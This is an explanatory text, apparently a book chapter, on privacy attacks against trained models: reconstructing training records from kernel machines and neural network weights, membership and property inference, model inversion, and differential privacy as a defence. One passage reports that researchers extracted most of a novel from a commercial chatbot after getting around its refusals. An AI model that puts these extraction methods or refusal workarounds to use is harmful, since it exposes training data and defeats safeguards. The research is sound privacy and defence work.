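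The series is infinite, so Lin stops at a chosen power, usually the fifth or lower. The features must lie between −1 and 1, and γ can be at most one divided by the number of features, so 2γ xᵢ·x stays between −2 and 2. At 2, the terms up to the fifth power add up to 7.27, compared with a true value of 7.39. Lin reports that the approximate classifiers were almost as accurate as the originals on data sets that included medical and credit records.

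The size of the new file depends on the number of features, not the number of support vectors. With 20 features and powers up to five, it contains 53,130 sums. With 100 features it would contain about 97 million, so Lin advises owners of such data to select the most useful features first.

An attacker who knows every support vector but one can sometimes recover the last even when the coefficients are secret, although Lin also argues that this is impossible. Suppose a machine has one feature and two support vectors, 1 and 3, with c₁ = 2 and c₂ = −1. The three sums are then 1, −1 and −7. An attacker who knows the first support vector multiplies each sum by its value, 1, and subtracts the result from the next sum. This removes the known vector's contribution and leaves −2 and −6. Dividing −6 by −2 gives the second support vector, 3.

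A machine with 300 support vectors and 20 features has 6,300 unknown values and coefficients, far fewer than the 53,130 sums. The sums may therefore determine all the records, although solving so many equations would be much harder than in the example. Lin's method is an improvement because it stops people from reading the records directly, but it doesn't guarantee that the records are safe.

### Recovering stored records from the answers

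An attacker may not need the model file to recover training records. Kernel logistic regression combines stored training records in the same way as a support vector machine, but returns a probability for each class. Each probability gives the attacker an equation whose unknowns include the stored records.

Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits. Each image had 64 pixels and there were ten classes, so there were 1,490 unknowns, made up of 1,280 pixel values, 200 coefficients and 10 biases. They set up 50,000 equations, ten for each answer. Starting from random images, they adjusted the images and coefficients until the copy's probabilities matched the target's. The resulting images clearly resembled individual training images.

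The attack in "Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" assumes that the attacker knows how many training records the model stores. Guessing too high does no harm, because the surplus records can have coefficients of zero. The paper also tests a guess that is too low, using a copy with room for ten records to attack a model that stored all 1,257 of its training images. The recovered images looked like averages of the digits in each class.

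Clark, Alten and colleagues (2020), in *No Classifier Left Behind*, used confidence information to extract individual training images, not just averages, from support vector machines with radial basis function kernels trained on thousands of images. More varied training sets made the attack more successful, probably because very different images affect the scores in separate regions.

*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) proves that query answers can be enough to reconstruct the training records of a model that returns the kernel sum itself. For a radial basis function kernel, slightly more than n(d + 1) random queries almost certainly determine every stored record, where n is the number of records and d the number of features. The number of unknowns is n(d + 1), since each record has d features and one coefficient.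 The theorem assumes that the attacker knows the kernel and finds a perfect fit, but it doesn't establish how hard that fit is to find.

The search often ends before reaching a perfect fit. Barzilai and colleagues trained models on 500 images each, either small photographs from CIFAR-10 or celebrities' faces, and counted how many images they recovered well by a standard similarity measure.

| Model | Photographs recovered | Faces recovered |
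|---|---|---|
| Kernel regression, Laplace kernel | 77% | 57% |
| Kernel regression, radial basis function kernel | 62.2% | 40.4% |
| Support vector machine, Laplace kernel | not in the comparison | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine, radial basis function kernel | not in the comparison | 3.4% |

The Laplace kernel uses the distance between two inputs, and the radial basis function kernel uses the square of that distance. The attack worked poorly on the support vector machines trained on faces, although Barzilai and colleagues saw no clear difference between the two kinds of model on photographs. For kernel regression, they recovered faces better by searching only among images that a pretrained image generator could produce, which raised the first figure for faces from 57% to 78.6%.

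The attack needs the numerical sum, but an ordinary support vector machine returns only the sum's sign. Withholding scores therefore protects the training records from this attack and slows model theft.

### Margin records in a neural network

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered training images from the weights alone. This counts against Lin's view that neural networks are less of a privacy problem because their files contain only weights and biases.

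Their method relies on a theorem about ReLU networks that sort records into two classes, +1 and −1. The network must have no connections that skip layers and no biases after the first layer. Training has to minimise cross-entropy in very small steps, reach a point where the network classifies every training record correctly, and then continue for a long time. The weights θ keep growing, but their proportions settle. Up to scale, they satisfy the conditions for a solution of this problem: find the shortest θ for which

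yᵢ Φ(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training record xᵢ,

where Φ is the network's output. (They may not be the best solution, only one that no small change improves to first order.) A support vector machine solves the same problem with w·x + b in place of Φ, and the weights have a similar form:

θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

The gradient ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ) gives the rate at which the output for record xᵢ changes with each weight. The coefficient λᵢ is positive only for records on the margin, which are the counterparts of support vectors. For a linear classifier without a bias, the gradient is xᵢ, so the formula becomes w = Σ aᵢyᵢxᵢ.

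A network can reveal more than a linear machine because it contains many such sums. With one hidden layer, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is the record times the neuron's outgoing weight if the neuron is on, and zero if it is off. Each neuron's weights are therefore a weighted sum of only the margin records that switch it on. If the email at (1, 4) is the only margin record that switches on a neuron, that neuron's weights are a multiple of (1, 4).

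### Searching for the records

In a deeper network, the attacker can't read off records like this, so Haim and colleagues search for them. She makes up random images and coefficients, computes the gradients with the stolen weights, and adjusts the images and coefficients to shrink

|θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)|².

The attacker adds penalties for negative coefficients and impossible pixel values. She doesn't need to know the labels or the exact number of records, because she can start with at least twice as many images as she expects to find and label half of them +1 and half −1. The surplus images end up as duplicates or with coefficients near zero. This resembles the search for an image that reproduces a hospital's shared gradient, but it needs only the finished model.

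Haim and colleagues first trained a network on 20 points in a plane and recovered all 20. They then trained networks on 500 images each, to tell animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones. The animal network had about 4.1 million weights, each giving an equation, and the 500 colour images contained about 1.5 million values to recover. *ImpMIA* (2025), which builds on the method, describes the result as dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images. Records away from the margin have a coefficient of zero, so the method isn't expected to find them.

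These networks were unusual in that each trained for a million passes over its 500 images and started with first-layer weights very close to zero. The animal network classified only 77.6% of new images correctly. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the attack to more than two classes, to other measures of error, and to training with a penalty on large weights. In 2024, Oz and colleagues extended it to classifiers that reuse a pretrained network. But *ImpMIA* notes that all these attacks work only for training sets of up to a few thousand records, and mostly on simple, fully connected networks.

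The weights may also fit more than one set of records. *On the Reconstruction of Training Data from Group Invariant Networks* (2024) applies the search to networks that ignore certain changes to the input, such as rotation. In such a network, a picture and its rotated copies have the same gradients, so an attacker can't tell from the equation which version was in the training set.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) studies attackers who know the weights but nothing else about the records. The true training set solves the equation, but other sets may solve it too. In a ReLU network, the gradient changes linearly with the input as long as no neuron switches on or off. An attacker could therefore replace a record x with x + u and x − u, each with half the coefficient, without changing the sum. If u also leaves the output unchanged, both false records lie on the margin. Knowing that the records are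 photographs helps the attacker reject such solutions, because few choices of u make both x + u and x − u look realistic.

### Was a record in the training set?

Membership inference reveals much less than reconstruction. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training set. *Reconstructing Training Data* (2022) calls this a minimal leak, since the answer is a single bit. For health data, even that bit may be sensitive, because a patient's presence in a data set may reveal that she had a test or treatment for a certain illness.

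An attacker who has the file of a support vector machine that stores its support vectors can sometimes confirm that a patient's record was in the training set just by finding it among them. Other models usually do better on records they were trained on, which an attacker can also use. Haim's animal network classified all of its training images correctly and 77.6% of new ones. An attacker who sees only the network's labels can guess "member" when the label is right and "non-member" when it is wrong. If half the test images are members, these guesses are correct for 100% of the members and 22.4% of the others, or about 61% overall.

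The attacker's success in this simple attack depends directly on overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training records and on new ones. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) found a clear relationship between overfitting and such attacks, in theory and in experiments. It also studied attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of a record tries to find a missing value, such as a diagnosis.

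An attacker can guess whether a record was in the training set better from confidence scores than from labels alone, because a model may classify two records correctly but give a higher score to the one it was trained on. Some records are easier to classify than others, so strong attacks compare the target model's score for a record with the scores of reference models, some trained with that record and some without it.

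*ImpMIA* uses the weights instead. It searches a pool of candidate records for those that best satisfy Haim's equation. The attacker can compute each candidate's gradient, so only the coefficients λᵢ are unknown. The equation is linear in them, so solving it is far easier than searching for every pixel. But the attacker needs the weights and a pool that includes training records, and the theory again covers only records on the margin.

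### Large language models

Language models typically train on enormous collections of text and see most documents only once or a few times, so individual documents leave weaker traces. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models to run a strong attack on models of up to a billion parameters. The attack worked better than guessing, but in practical settings, given one text from the training set and one from outside it, it scored the training text higher less than 70% of the time.

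Some earlier papers had reported much better results, often because of how they built their tests. Researchers who don't control the training may treat texts from before a model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. An attack can then succeed by detecting names, events or dates that appear only in the later texts. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr separated the two groups in several published tests without using the model, and did better than the published attacks. A fair test needs members and non-members drawn at random from the same collection, which usually requires the developer's help.

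Memorised text is easier to demonstrate, because a long passage that matches a book word for word is very unlikely to be a coincidence. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, although the largest models had not memorised most books.

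Commercial chatbots can reproduce books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, gave four models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after getting around its refusals. They got 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

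Many copies and quotations of this novel exist online, so the result is weak evidence about whether an attacker could extract a private letter that appeared once in the training data. Extraction is also easiest for an attacker who already has the opening of the text. But some documents may still be at risk even when membership tests have a low average success rate, since a model may have memorised some texts far better than others.

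### Model inversion

In model inversion, the attacker picks a class and searches for the input that the model gives the highest probability of belonging to it. In a face recognition model, each class is one person, so the result may be a recognisable picture of that person. Fredrikson and colleagues demonstrated this on a model of 40 people's faces.

Inversion produces a typical or extreme member of the class, which is usually not a training record. For the spam filter, it would produce an email from a complete stranger with as many links as the service allows. That tells the attacker nothing about any particular email. Inversion threatens privacy mainly when everything in a class concerns the same person.

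Without access to the weights, the attack on the face model needed about 20,600 queries per person, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this by first using 41,216 queries, about a tenth of the number of parameters, to train a copy whose probabilities differed from the target's by around 0.001. They then ran the inversion on the copy, without further queries to the target, and got faces that looked the same as those from the original model.

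Copying the model also makes the attack harder to interrupt. In the original attack, each query depends on earlier answers, and recovering all 40 faces would have taken about 16 hours. Tramèr and colleagues could send all their queries in one batch and then fit the copy on their own computer, which took ten hours.

### Facts about the whole training set

An attacker may want to learn a property of the training set as a whole. For example, a company that sells speech recognition might want to know which accents are in a more successful competitor's training data. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) introduced an attack for this purpose, now usually called property inference. The attacker collects data sets with and without the property, trains a classifier on each, and then trains another classifier to predict from a model's parameters whether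 its training data had the property. The attacker then applies this last classifier to the target's parameters.

They tested it on support vector machines that distinguish web traffic from DNS traffic (requests that look up the address of a website). They trained 70 machines, half on records in which all the web traffic went to Google's search engine and half on records in which none did. The records contained no network addresses. The second classifier, a decision tree, learned to recognise Google traffic from the machines' support vectors and classified about 96% of 5,291 support vectors correctly.

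This test was easier than a real attack because it compared Google-only traffic with traffic that included none from Google, an extreme difference that a competitor would rarely face. The figure also counts support vectors, and the test appears to have mixed vectors from the same machines into the training and test data. In a similar experiment, Ateniese and colleagues could tell from the parameters of speech recognisers, which were neither neural networks nor support vector machines, whether the training speakers had an Indian accent.

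Swapping two hidden neurons doesn't change a neural network's output, so the same weight can appear in a different place in each network. This makes the attack harder because the second classifier has to allow for these differences.

### Differential privacy

A mathematical guarantee against membership inference and reconstruction has to limit how much any single record can affect the model. Differential privacy does this by adding randomness. A training procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

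Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) is in S].

Suppose an attacker knows every record except one patient's and thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient is in the training set. With ε = 0.1, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5%. The limit is 73% with ε = 1 and 99.3% with ε = 5, so the guarantee gives little protection when ε is large.

An ordinary support vector machine can't satisfy the definition, because it contains no randomness, and one that stores its support vectors even reveals some records exactly. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2012), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, add random noise to the weights. To see how much noise this takes, suppose the owner trains a linear machine without a bias by minimising

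|w|²/2 + (C/n) · (sum of the violations),

where n is the number of records and no record is longer than 1. Replacing one record then moves w by at most 2C/n. With C = 10 and 1,000 records, that is 0.02. For ε = 1 and two features, noise of typical size 0.03 per weight is enough to hide the change.

With 1,000 features, however, the noise has to be about 0.63 per weight. The weight vector can't be longer than about 4.5 in this example, so a typical weight would be 0.14 or less, and the noise would be more than four times as large. With 100,000 records instead of 1,000, the noise falls to 0.006. Differential privacy therefore reduces accuracy least when there are many records and few features.

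For radial basis function kernels, Rubinstein and colleagues replace the kernel with a list of random features whose dot products approximate it. The machine then stores a weight for each feature and no support vectors, much as in Lin's method. The added noise provides a guarantee that Lin's sums lack. They also prove that no method can approximate the original machine very closely and still satisfy the definition with a very small ε.

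The usual method for training neural networks with differential privacy limits the length of each record's gradient and adds noise at every training step, which tends to reduce accuracy considerably. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reported 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and no extra data, while ordinary networks reach more than 95%. The paper used a common variant of the definition that allows the guarantee to fail with a tiny probability. With ε = 8, an attacker could in theory become almost certain that a record was in the training data, although actual attacks usually achieve much less than the definition allows.

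In 2025, Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in this way. It set ε to 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens and compared the model's abilities to those of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it is weaker for information that appears in many sequences.

Differential privacy isn't designed to hide facts about the whole training set. If two training sets differ in 10,000 records, the definition allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of up to exp(10,000ε). For ε = 0.1, that is exp(1,000), which is too large to be a real limit. Ateniese and colleagues tested this with a program that sorts network traffic into groups. After they added noise to make the program differentially private, the centres of the groups still showed whether the training data contained Google traffic.
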